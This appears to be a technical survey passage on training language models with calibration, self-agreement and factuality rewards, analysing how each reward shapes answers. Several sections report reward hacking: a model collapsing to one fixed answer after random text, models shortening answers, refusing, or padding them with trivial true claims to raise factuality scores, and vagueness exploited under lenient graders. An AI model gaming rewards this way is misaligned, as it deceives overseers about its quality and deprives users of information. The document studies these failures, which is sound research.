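A calibration reward could plausibly favour conventional answers, because training text contains many confirmations and corrections of common claims and few of rare ones, which may leave a model better calibrated on common claims. It could also penalise conventional answers, because a model may be very sure of a popular misconception. If the answer key is right and the model states 0.9 for an answer that the grader accepts only 30 per cent of the time, the average reward is −0.27. The calibration term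 then pushes the model away from the conventional answer harder than correctness alone would. Which effect is larger depends on how well calibrated the model is on common facts compared with rare ones, after training has removed any overconfidence that the two share.

Even a weak preference for familiar answers could matter if it recurred on every question. Wilson and colleagues measured a similar effect using a reward that picks one of the model's responses at random and rewards every response with the same answer, which favours frequent answers on all questions. The resulting update had a cosine of 0.96 with the correct one, so the loss is small, but adding more questions doesn't average it away.

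Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. They trained Qwen3-8B with the correctness-only reward and with RLCR on three kinds of task, then drew three answers to each question and counted how many were different. On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases where several diagnoses can be right, the share of distinct answers was 0.62 after correctness-only training and 0.50 after RLCR. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the shares were 0.59 after correctness-only training and 0.62 after RLCR. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the correctness-only model wrote 2.09 different programs out of three on average, and the RLCR model wrote 2.13.

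The calibration term was associated with less varied answers only on the medical cases. The RLCR model was also right more often on those cases (55 against 50 per cent), so its answers may have varied less because it had settled on better diagnoses. Variety is a rough measure of conventionality, since a model can repeat an unusual answer as consistently as a common one.

### Rewarding agreement directly

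Agreement rewards need no answer key and are given when a model's answer matches its own judgement or its other answers. In 2021, ryan_greenblatt's *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI* proposed asking a second copy of a model whether the first copy's answers were truthful, and training the first to give answers that the second judges truthful more often. ryan_greenblatt thought the model would likely adapt its style to appear more truthful to itself, and was unsure how much more truthful it would become.

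The most common version today uses a majority vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sampled 64 responses to each question, took the most frequent final answer as the label, and rewarded responses that matched it. They trained on the test questions without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition mathematics problems, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1 to 54.9 per cent, although its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent.

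At the start of training on AIME, the vote was right on only 37 per cent of the problems, but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct because the model's wrong answers were scattered. Suppose that 10 of 64 responses share a wrong answer that wins the vote, 4 give the right answer, and the other 50 give various other wrong answers. The first 10 wrongly get a reward and the next 4 wrongly get none, but the other 50 correctly get none. GPQA questions are multiple-choice, so wrong answers can't scatter as widely, which may partly explain the small gains there.

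Later in training, as the model becomes more consistent, more of its responses share the most frequent answer, and if that answer is wrong, more of the rewards are wrong too. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, a 2025 paper on self-rewarding training, states as a proposition that, for a single question, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most frequent answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. For example, if 40 per cent of responses initially give one answer, and 35 and 25 per cent give two others, all responses eventually give the first.

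In practice, however, the proposition is weaker because a model trains on many questions at once. Wilson and colleagues found that at ordinary batch sizes, a question's own reward accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest comes from the other questions, whose rewards adjust the same weights. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of them. Mistakes specific to single problems cancelled out, as random errors in an answer key do.

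Training on votes still improved the model, but more narrowly than training on a real answer key. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of a single response on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with the key. The accuracy of the most frequent answer among 64 responses rose by 3 points with votes and 10 with the key. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give more consistently the answer it already gave most often.

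### Collapse into a single answer

Longer training can undo even that gain. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 responses to each problem, with 16 problems per step. On two of their three training sets, the model's best accuracy on separate test problems was about the same as when it was trained with correct answers. On the third, DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

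The reward rose sharply just as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. If all 32 responses to a problem give the same answer, each gets the full reward, so giving one fixed answer to everything is an optimal policy. This is the model's most frequent answer, but it isn't a conventional one, since no person would give it. If the answer key is drawn from common opinion, a model at least has to learn what people believe about each question.

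When the researchers trained on the 30 AIME problems instead, the model again settled on one answer per problem but stayed accurate. They suggest that with so few problems, the model soon answers all of them consistently, and the reward then stops changing it. With a large supply of new problems, the reward keeps pushing the model towards consistency until it learns a shortcut.

Three remedies helped. The first was to stop training at the peak, which the researchers could locate with correct answers to 1 per cent of the problems. The second was to take the votes from a fixed copy of the original model, so that the labels couldn't drift as the model trained. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse considerably. The researchers could identify these problems by the size of the majority, so this remedy needed no correct answers.

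This failure appears to be general. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a 2026 study of training without answer keys, concludes that all rewards based on a model's own outputs amplify its existing preferences and eventually fail, whatever the training settings. They help at first where the model's confidence correlates with correctness. The study recommends using them to adapt a model to a particular set of questions, not to build new abilities.

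Taking more votes doesn't solve the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. One is chance, because a small sample may not show which answer the model gives most often. The other is bias, which occurs when that most frequent answer is wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer 45 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent, a small sample will sometimes pick the right one by luck, but a very large sample will almost always pick the wrong one. Wang and colleagues point out that bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision, so their method deals only with chance, by making training more cautious where the vote is unreliable.

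Voting also works poorly when a question has several good answers, because it rewards one and counts the rest as mistakes. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses this case, where a training method has to estimate which answers are correct and also keep the answers varied.

### Agreement checked against a key

Agreement among a model's answers can also measure its confidence. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) sample several answers instead of asking the model to state a probability. They group answers with the same meaning and treat the model as confident if most fall into one group. Their calibration reward uses both this agreement and an answer key. The reward for a right answer is the share of the other responses that agree with it, and the reward for a wrong answer is the share that disagree.

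This reward discourages the repeated errors that a majority vote rewards. But without a correctness reward, it can favour a group of responses that are all wrong over a group in which half are right. In a group of eight, if four are right and four give different wrong answers, each right one earns 3/7, because three of the other seven agree with it, and each wrong one earns 1, because none of the others agree with it. The average is 0.71. If all eight are wrong in different ways, the average is 1. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA with this reward alone reduced accuracy from 0.19 to about 0.03 within 2,000 examples.

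The full method adds 1 for a right answer and increases the agreement part's weight from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. This raised accuracy to 0.27, compared with 0.31 under the correctness-only reward. The calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26, and AUROC was 0.91 instead of 0.81. Averaged over four datasets, accuracy stayed within 0.02 of correctness-only training for all three models tested.

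The added 1 reduces the flaw but doesn't remove it. With a weight of 1, an answer that all the other responses share earns 2 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, which averages 2p if p is its chance of being right. A wrong answer that no other response gives earns 1. So when the model's best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right, a unique wrong answer has the higher expected reward. This pushes the model away from conventional answers and may account for some of the lost accuracy on HotpotQA. The reward therefore fails the safety condition that RLCR satisfies.

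### Several answers in one response

A model that may give only one answer has to leave out the engineer. With Puri and colleagues' multi-answer version of RLCR, it can give both names, because it gives K different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the K confidences. In one example, a patient is feverish, underweight and coughing up blood, and the model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each.

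With K = 2 and accurate confidences, listing the celebrated inventor and the engineer scores 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 on average, so including the engineer is better than replacing him with a name that is certainly wrong, which scores 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. The key still determines the confidences, so the model would give the engineer 0.2 and list the celebrated inventor first.

The researchers compared three answers per question with three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer. The figures for the models trained with RLCR changed as follows.

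| Task | Right answers per set of three | First answer right | Calibration error of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus (diagnosis) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.55 → 0.43 | 0.02 → 0.01 |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.13 → 0.31 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.89 → 1.38 | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.53 → 0.37 |

The sets contained more right answers on every task, but the first answer was right less often on the medical cases, so a user who wants a single diagnosis would do better with the ordinary RLCR model.

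The researchers also compared the variety of 30 answers per medical case, using models trained without the calibration term. The multi-answer model gave about eight different diagnoses and the single-answer model about four. Some of that difference arose because each set of three answers had to contain three different diagnoses. But the multi-answer model also found more of the correct diagnoses, so some of the extra variety was useful. Training mattered as well as the request for more answers. When asked for three diagnoses at once, the single-answer RLCR model averaged only 0.49 correct ones per set.

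On HotpotQA, the multi-answer model tended to give three confidences that added up to 1, which implies that one of the answers must be right. The right answer was among the three less than 30 per cent of the time. Accurate confidences would usually have added up to much less than 1 and received more reward, but training didn't correct this. The researchers attribute the failure to too little exploration, meaning that the model rarely produced lower totals and training had few chances to reward them.

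## Hedged, vaguer and shorter claims

A model limited to one answer and one confidence can still hedge by answering "either the celebrated inventor or the engineer". It can also be vaguer, dating a treaty to "the 1920s" when its best guess is 4 May 1923. In a longer text, it can leave the date out.

A model that hedges a claim, makes it vaguer or shortens it replaces it with a *weaker claim*, one that is true in more possible situations and so tells the reader less. If a painter was born in Paris, "Paris or Lyon" is also true. If a treaty dates from 4 May 1923, it also dates from the 1920s. If the painter was born in Paris in 1901, she was born in Paris. A weaker claim is therefore always at least as probable as the one it replaces. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) expresses this in terms of possible worlds. A precise claim commits the speaker to a small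 set of worlds, a vague claim commits the speaker to a larger set, and declining to answer commits the speaker only to the set of all worlds, which rules nothing out.

Lowering the stated confidence in a precise claim does not change p, the probability that the claim is correct. "4 May 1923" is true in the same situations whether the model gives it a confidence of 0.4 or 0.9. If p is 0.4, lowering the confidence from 0.9 to its honest value of 0.4 raises the average RLCR reward from −0.09 to 0.16. Making a weaker claim, however, raises p. For example, if the grader accepts any true answer, a model might have a 0.4 chance of being correct when it names the day, 0.7 when it names only the year and 0.95 when it names only the decade.

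| Answer | Success probability | Correctness-only reward | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 1923 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 1923 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| The 1920s | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Neither reward prevents the model from giving an answer even vaguer than the decade. "The twentieth century" might earn 0.99, and "at some time in the past" would earn 1.

Leaving claims out has the same effect when the grader marks a text as a whole. If a paragraph makes five independent claims, each with a 0.9 chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 0.59, compared with 0.9 for a paragraph that makes just one of them.

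### What the grader accepts

A grader that accepts only the exact day removes the incentive to be vague about dates. An answer that gives only the year or decade counts as wrong and earns 0 at best under RLCR, while the precise guess still earns 0.16. Exact-match graders work this way. The one used on HotpotQA, for example, rejects "French" as Jacques Sernas's nationality. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA results therefore can't show whether RLCR would make answers vaguer under a more lenient grader.

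Lenient graders are common for other tasks, partly because strict ones are unfair. Jiang and colleagues complain that many automatic graders reject answers just because they are less specific than the key. For their experiments on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions, they rewrote the language-model grader's instructions so that it would accept such answers.

Answers that list alternatives raise a similar problem. Suppose a painter's birthplace is Paris with probability 0.5 and Lyon with probability 0.4. An exact-match grader rejects "Paris or Lyon" whichever city is correct. A grader that only checks whether the key appears somewhere in the answer accepts it with probability 0.9, so the hedge has an expected reward of 0.81 under RLCR, compared with 0.25 for "Paris" alone.

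Giving half credit for an answer that names two candidates removes the incentive to hedge under the correctness-only reward, but a calibration term can undo this. With correctness alone, the hedge earns 0.45 on average and "Paris" earns 0.5. In general, dividing the credit by the number of candidates gives an expected reward equal to the average of their probabilities, which is never more than the highest one. With a calibration term, if the model's confidence refers to whether the right city is among those it named, the hedge loses only 0.09 in Brier score and "Paris" loses 0.25. The hedge then earns 0.36 and "Paris" 0.25. Half credit also makes the bonus for being right smaller than the RLCR theorem requires, so a hedge with a success probability below 0.5 would earn less than a deliberate failure. The multi-answer version of RLCR avoids both problems by fixing the number of answers and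 asking for a separate confidence in each.

### Paying for detail

If the grader accepts weaker claims and nothing else in the reward favours detail, the correctness-only reward and RLCR both favour the vaguest answer. When another part of the reward does favour detail, the calibration term changes how large that part has to be for a more detailed answer to score higher.

Replacing a precise answer with success probability p₁ with a vaguer one with success probability p₂ raises the expected correctness-only reward by p₂ − p₁. RLCR multiplies this gain by p₁ + p₂, as it does for conventional answers. The calibration term therefore strengthens the incentive to be vague when p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1 and weakens it when the sum is less than 1. This threshold doesn't depend on the weight of the Brier term, and it is the same for log loss because both penalties are highest at p = 0.5 and fall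 symmetrically on either side.

If the model has a 0.7 chance of getting the year right and a 0.95 chance of getting the decade right, giving the decade instead of the year raises the expected reward by 0.25 under the correctness-only reward and by 0.41 under RLCR. A bonus of 0.3 for giving the year would keep the model precise under the correctness-only reward but not under RLCR. On a much harder question, the probabilities might be 0.1 and 0.35. Giving the decade would again raise the expected reward by 0.25 under the correctness-only reward, but by only 0.11 under RLCR, so a bonus of 0.2 would keep the model precise only under RLCR.

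If the bonus is the same for every question, RLCR could thus make a model vague about things it nearly knows and precise about things it hardly knows. Readers would probably prefer the opposite, although the model would at least give its wild guesses low confidence.

In longer texts, the incentive to leave out claims depends largely on how the reward combines them. If the whole paragraph gets one mark, cutting the five claims to one gains 0.31 under the correctness-only reward and 0.46 under RLCR. If the grader marks each claim separately, the reward can be the average or the sum of the marks. Take three claims with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. Leaving out the last one raises the average from 0.77 to 0.90 under the correctness-only reward and from 0.62 to 0.81 under RLCR. It lowers the sum by 0.5 under the correctness-only reward but by only 0.25 under RLCR. While averaging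 rewards leaving out weaker claims, summing rewards adding claims, however trivial, because each one raises the sum.

### Accuracy against informativeness

Psychologists and statisticians studied this trade-off long before language models. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) found that people rating estimates given as ranges often prefer a narrow range that just misses the truth to a very wide one that contains it. Their model adds two penalties. The first is the distance between the truth and the middle of the range, divided by the range's width, and the second is a multiple of the logarithm of the width.

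If the true year is 1923 and the multiple is 1, "1920 to 1922" gets a penalty of 2/2 + ln 2 = 1.69, and "1800 to 2000" gets 23/200 + ln 200 = 5.41. The first estimate is much more useful to most readers, even though it misses the true year and the second includes it. A grader that accepts any true answer would score the second higher.

In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people who can choose how precisely to answer questions from memory tend to give the most precise answer that still reaches some minimum level of confidence. In the treaty example, someone with a minimum of 0.6 would give the year, and someone with a minimum of 0.9 would give the decade. The minimum sets a point at which to stop making the answer vaguer, which the correctness-only reward and RLCR both lack.

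A scoring rule can also charge for vagueness directly. Winkler (1972), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Interval Estimation*, analysed scores for ranges that are supposed to contain the truth with a given probability, 1 − α. The standard version, in which lower is better, is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth falls outside the range),

where l and u are the ends of the range. For an 80 per cent range, α is 0.2, so each year of error costs 10 points. If the treaty dates from 1923, "1920 to 1929" scores 9 and "1922 to 1924" scores 2. If it dates from 1927, the first range still scores 9, but the second scores 2 + 30 = 32.

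The score also determines how vague an honest forecaster should be. Moving the upper end of the range one year later loses 1 point but recovers about 10 points whenever the truth lies beyond that end. This is worth doing as long as the chance that the truth lies beyond it is above 0.1. The same applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves out a tenth of the probability on each side. A forecaster who knows more can give a narrower range and get a better score.

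### Rewards for factual accuracy

The width of a range of years shows how vague it is, but a phrase like "a renowned engineer" has no width, so researchers who train models to write longer texts usually measure detail by counting claims. Most evidence on vagueness comes from this work, which rewards factual accuracy rather than calibration. It shows how strongly rewarding correctness alone favours weaker claims, but not what a calibration term would add.

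In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the strictest form of such a reward. A language model split each answer into claims and checked them against reference documents. The answer earned 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise. The researchers expected this to favour short answers, so they subtracted up to 0.2 from answers with little detail.

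The penalty was probably too small. If each claim has a 0.95 chance of being right, a rich answer with 20 claims earns an average reward of 0.36. A bare answer with five claims earns an average of 0.77, or 0.57 after the full penalty. The models reduced their errors by writing answers that were too short or uninformative, which the researchers describe as reward hacking.

The results for Qwen3-4B show what the model lost. FActScore tests biographies, LongFact tests detailed answers on a range of topics, and FACTS Grounding tests answers based on a supplied document. The last column shows the number of claims multiplied by the share that were right.

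| Test | Claims per answer | Share of claims right | Right claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 29% → 76% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 90% → 97% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 84% → 93% | 7.1 → 3.9 |

Training clearly improved the biographies. Most of the original claims were false, and the trained model made fewer claims in total but more true ones. On the other two tests, most of the original claims were already true, so shortening the answers mainly removed true claims. With a supplied document, the reader lost almost half of the correct information.

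The share of answers without any error rose from 5 to 44 per cent on FActScore. This overstates the improvement, because the researchers counted refusals as correct, since an answer with no claims contains no false ones. The trained model refused about 30 per cent of these questions.

Wang and colleagues tried two rewards to restore detail. In the first, a language model compared each answer with one from the untrained model and gave a point if the new answer was more informative, regardless of accuracy. This didn't noticeably increase the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the untrained model's long answers contained so many errors that the comparing model rated the short ones higher anyway. The second reward was the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the untrained model's answer, capped at 1. With this reward, answers became longer late in training,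 but accuracy was the lowest of all the variants on all three tests.

### True but beside the point

When the reward is the share of claims that are right, a model can raise it by padding its answer instead of shortening it. If five of a model's ten claims are right, adding 20 facts that everyone knows raises the share from 50 to 83 per cent.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe a long, accurate answer from their early experiments that barely addressed the question. Asked who Leon Wildes is, their model said that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

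To prevent this, the researchers combined three rewards. The first was the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims plus one. The second was a multiple of the logarithm of the number of supported claims plus one. The third was a bonus of 0.1 if a language model rated the answer above the original model's. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of these rewards and tested it on six sets of questions. The last column gives the win rate of its answers against the original model's, as judged by GPT-4o.

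| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (weight 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (detail weight 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
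| All three (detail weight 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for accuracy alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, although the researchers warn elsewhere in the paper that such rewards lead to short answers. One reason may be the 1 that the researchers added to the denominator only to avoid dividing by zero. With it, an answer containing a single correct claim scores 0.5, while ten correct claims score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98, so very short answers score badly.

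Adding the reward for detail improved both accuracy and detail but lowered the win rate to 36.9 per cent. The researchers read the answers and found that the model had inflated both figures with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Counting claims therefore doesn't stop a model from making weak ones, because "Immigration law governs who may enter a country" counts as much as the date of a court case and is much less likely to be wrong.

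The preference bonus raised the win rate above 50 per cent but slightly reduced accuracy. The bonus was no longer enough to raise the win rate that far when the weight on detail was ten times as high.

A checklist can also be used to penalise omissions. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each question from a model before training, checked their claims against Wikipedia, and listed the confirmed ones. During training, one part of the reward was the share of this list that the new answer covered, and another was the average truthfulness of the answer's claims, as estimated by a separate model.

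Training Qwen2.5-14B on truthfulness alone raised the share of correct claims on LongWiki, a test based on Wikipedia articles, from 44 to 72 per cent. Recall, which measures how much of the expected information an answer contains, fell from 0.66 to 0.37. On Factory, a set of particularly difficult questions, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 15 per cent of the time. When truthfulness had half the weight and the checklist rewards had the rest, the share of correct claims on LongWiki still rose to 55 per cent. Recall rose slightly, to 0.68, and the judge preferred the trained model's answers on Factory 66 per cent of the time.

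On LongFact, recall rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.63, even with truthfulness alone. A different method, which used the model's own estimate of whether a claim was true, cut recall to 0.23 and won only 9 per cent of comparisons. That method resembles an agreement reward, since it relies on the model's own estimates to determine which claims are safe.

### The case for vagueness

A weaker claim can be more useful than a precise one, so making one isn't always a way of avoiding work. Someone who wants to know whether a building is older than the Second World War learns more from "the 1920s", given with 95 per cent confidence, than from "4 May 1923", given with 40 per cent. The second answer has a 60 per cent chance of getting the day wrong, and the reader can't tell whether the year or the decade would be wrong too.

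Jiang and colleagues designed their method to produce vaguer claims. They argue that people who are unsure often give a less precise answer instead of adding "possibly" or a percentage, whose meaning can be unclear. A plain but imprecise claim is also easier for other programs to use.

Their method first samples 100 answers to a question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o groups answers with the same meaning, and the method starts with the largest group. It then adds the other groups, beginning with those closest in meaning to the first, to produce sets that cover 20, 30 and eventually all 100 answers. For example, if the most frequent answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more frequent, because neighbouring years are easier to describe together. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that fits the answers inside it and excludes those outside.

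For the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, this produced "Kiev", then "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", then the same phrase without "central or eastern".

The last step is to decide how vague to make the claims. The researchers graded the claims for half of the questions and used a statistical test to find how many of the 100 answers a set must cover for the claims to reach a target accuracy. The test guarantees, with high probability, that the same threshold will reach the target on new questions of the same kind. On SimpleQA, the target accuracies were only 5 to 45 per cent. Accuracy on the other half of the questions stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower limit, so the claims weren't much vaguer than they had to be. The guarantee also held on 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

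The researchers report that their small model became more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. But the 38.2 per cent they quote for GPT-4o comes from the original grading, which penalises answers less specific than the answer key, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

Simply asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to be less specific worked badly. It often replaced a name with "someone" or "something", and its vagueness had little to do with its uncertainty. The researchers therefore trained it on 3,770 of their rewritten claims. The trained model left "The United States was founded on July 4th, 1776" unchanged even when asked for high confidence. It reduced Miguel Díaz's birth date, 8 May 1994, first to the year 1994 and then to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is almost certainly safe but useless to readers.

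With this method, a person sets the target accuracy, and the method looks for the most specific claim that meets it. When a model is instead trained with the correctness-only reward or RLCR under a lenient grader, the reward gives it no incentive to stop making its claims vaguer until they are certain to be correct.

### A confidence for every sentence

*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a calibration reward for longer texts. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It to put a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model also scored each sentence from 0 to 10, and the reward was a form of log loss averaged over the sentences, plus a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers wanted the model to give false sentences a low confidence, and did not intend to penalise the sentences themselves.

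In theory, this reward should lead to weaker claims or even false ones. In the published code, a certainly true sentence with full confidence earns 33.1 points and a certainly false one with zero confidence earns 31.6. If the fact-checker gives either 0 or 10, a sentence with an honest confidence earns an average of 27.7 points when it has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and 30.9 when it has a 90 per cent chance. The bonus is therefore far too small to satisfy the RLCR condition, and a model could raise its average by leaving out doubtful sentences, replacing them with safe generalities, or writing obvious falsehoods. The researchers list the model's ability to revise its content for better calibration as an advantage of reinforcement learning.

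They looked for such behaviour and found no sign of it. After training, the models' answers were about as long and as accurate as before, and their sentences and vocabulary were as varied. A manual check of 100 answers per training method found no repetitive or template-like text.

None of these checks measures how specific the sentences are. "He worked in motor racing" and "He was chief designer at Benetton" are almost the same length, and a text full of sentences like the first could still have a varied vocabulary. But the unchanged accuracy is some evidence against a large shift towards vaguer sentences, which would have raised it, or deliberate falsehoods, which would have lowered it. Training also included a penalty for moving away from the original model, which may have prevented larger changes.

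The best evidence that the models learned to judge their sentences comes from a second test, in which the researchers gave them texts another model had written and asked only for the confidences. On WildHallu, a set of questions about things users had asked chatbots about, the Brier score on these texts fell from 0.091 after supervised training to 0.057 after reinforcement learning. When the models wrote their own texts, it fell from 0.089 to 0.060. The improvement was no larger when the models could choose what to write, so it can be explained without assuming that they learned to write easier sentences.

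### Scoring what the reader learns

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* by scoring a reader's forecast. Their model writes a paragraph on a topic, with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A reader then uses the paragraph to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

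The model doesn't choose the question, and nothing it writes can change the answer. This restores the assumption behind classical scoring rules, that the forecaster can't influence the predicted event. The model can still write a vague paragraph, but it can't replace a question about the year with one about the decade.

Suppose the treaty is known to date from the 1920s, and the model's evidence supports a probability of 0.7 for 1923, with the remaining 0.3 spread evenly over the other nine years. If the paragraph gives only the decade, a sensible reader gives each year a probability of 0.1, and the reward is ln 0.1 = −2.30. If it gives 1923 a 70 per cent chance and mentions that another year in the decade is possible, the average reward is 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.033 = −1.27. If it claims that 1923 is certain, the reader gives every other year a probability of 0, and the average reward is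 minus infinity. The best paragraph therefore conveys all the model's information about the question, including its uncertainty.

In this scheme, naming alternatives is useful to the extent that it helps the reader. "Paris or Lyon" is better than "Paris" alone if both are plausible, and "Paris, with 80 per cent confidence, or else Lyon" is better still if the figure is justified.

Using human readers during training would have been too expensive, so Band and colleagues trained two models to simulate a reader. The first extracts possible answers from the paragraph, and the second assigns each a probability. Any answer that the paragraph doesn't mention gets a probability of 0, so empty text earns the lowest possible reward. They trained Llama 2 7B this way on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and compared it with a version trained by reinforcement learning to include the right answer, without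 expressing confidence. The simulated readers' forecasts were much better calibrated with the new model's paragraphs and at least as accurate. The same was true of human readers, who were told to ignore what they already knew.

Some vagueness still appeared when the researchers asked for biographies, which were not used in training. They checked every claim in these texts instead of asking a reader questions. The new model's claims were more accurate than the comparison model's, which the researchers attribute to a higher share of claims that were less "precise" but still correct. In one biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the comparison model gives several dates and team moves, some of them false. The new model gives a 75 per cent chance that he was a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, leaves open whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, and uses "certain"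 only for the claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars.

The scoring rule probably didn't cause this, because the gain in accuracy had already appeared after the first stage of training. In that stage, the model learned to imitate summaries of many of its own answers, with confidences based on how often each claim occurred. These summaries may well have left out details that appeared in only one or two answers. The later reinforcement learning could only partly correct this, because it scored each paragraph on a single question and so didn't penalise vagueness about anything else.

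## Answer formats that the grader reads reliably

"1923", "The treaty dates from 1923" and "nineteen twenty-three" make the same claim, but a grader may accept the first and reject the other two. A model can therefore raise its chance of being marked correct by learning which format the grader accepts most reliably, without making its answers vaguer.

### From text to mark

The grader first has to find the answer. Damani and colleagues have the model put its reasoning, answer, analysis and confidence between separate pairs of tags, and the grader compares only the text between the answer tags with the key. Tan and colleagues used similar tags for one model and JSON, a common format for structured data, for two others. JSON can break when a quotation mark inside the answer ends it too early, or when the response reaches the length limit before closing its last bracket. Backslashes can also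 cause errors, because they have a special meaning in JSON but are common in the code for typesetting mathematics. Unless the model doubles the backslash, the code for a fraction, `\frac`, turns into an invisible control character followed by "rac".

The grader then compares the answer with the key. An exact-match grader rejects "in Paris" if the key is "Paris". For HotpotQA, Tan and colleagues instead used ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, and accepted any answer that scored above 0.7. With the usual version of ROUGE-1, this threshold still rejects "in Paris", which scores 0.67 against "Paris", but accepts "Second Battle of the Marne" when the key is "First Battle of the Marne", because four of the five words match and the score is 0.8.

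Both groups graded mathematics with math-verify, a program that converts the answer and the key into mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equal. It can accept 0.5 for 1/2, but it can't accept an answer it fails to convert, which is one way rule-based graders reject correct answers in mathematics.

A language model can also act as the judge and recognise a correct answer worded differently from the answer key. Damani and colleagues used one to test their models on short factual questions. They showed it the question, the key and the extracted answer, but left out the reasoning because they thought it might bias the judge. A judge that doesn't see the reasoning can't give credit for a right answer that appears only there.

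Researchers also avoid questions that their graders handle badly. Tan and colleagues tried to remove yes/no and multiple-choice questions from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, because the question often called for a different format from the one in the answer key. For example, the key might be "B" when the model writes out the text of the option.

### What a readable answer is worth

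Suppose an answer has a 0.8 chance of being true. The grader reads it correctly 98 per cent of the time if it is a bare number and 85 per cent of the time if it is a sentence, and marks every misread answer wrong. The success probability is then 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784 for the number and 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 for the sentence. The table also shows a harder question, where the answer has only a 0.3 chance of being true. The model states its confidence honestly in every case.

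| Chance of being true | Reward | Bare number | Sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Correctness only | 0.784 | 0.680 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | RLCR | 0.615 | 0.462 | 0.152 |
| 0.3 | Correctness only | 0.294 | 0.255 | 0.039 |
| 0.3 | RLCR | 0.086 | 0.065 | 0.021 |

Both rewards favour the number. As with conventional answers, RLCR multiplies the difference between the two success probabilities by their sum, so it strengthens the preference on the easier question and weakens it on the harder one. With these reading rates, the effect switches from weakening to strengthening when the answer's chance of being true rises past about 0.55.

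The calculation assumes that the model gives every answer the same confidence. If it knew which 80 per cent of its answers were true, only the grader's misreadings would remain uncertain. The average RLCR reward would be 0.8 × 0.98² = 0.77 for numbers and 0.8 × 0.85² = 0.58 for sentences. The difference would grow to 0.19, while the difference under a correctness-only reward would still be 0.10. Under RLCR, a reliable format therefore raises the reward more for a model that can tell which of its answers are true.

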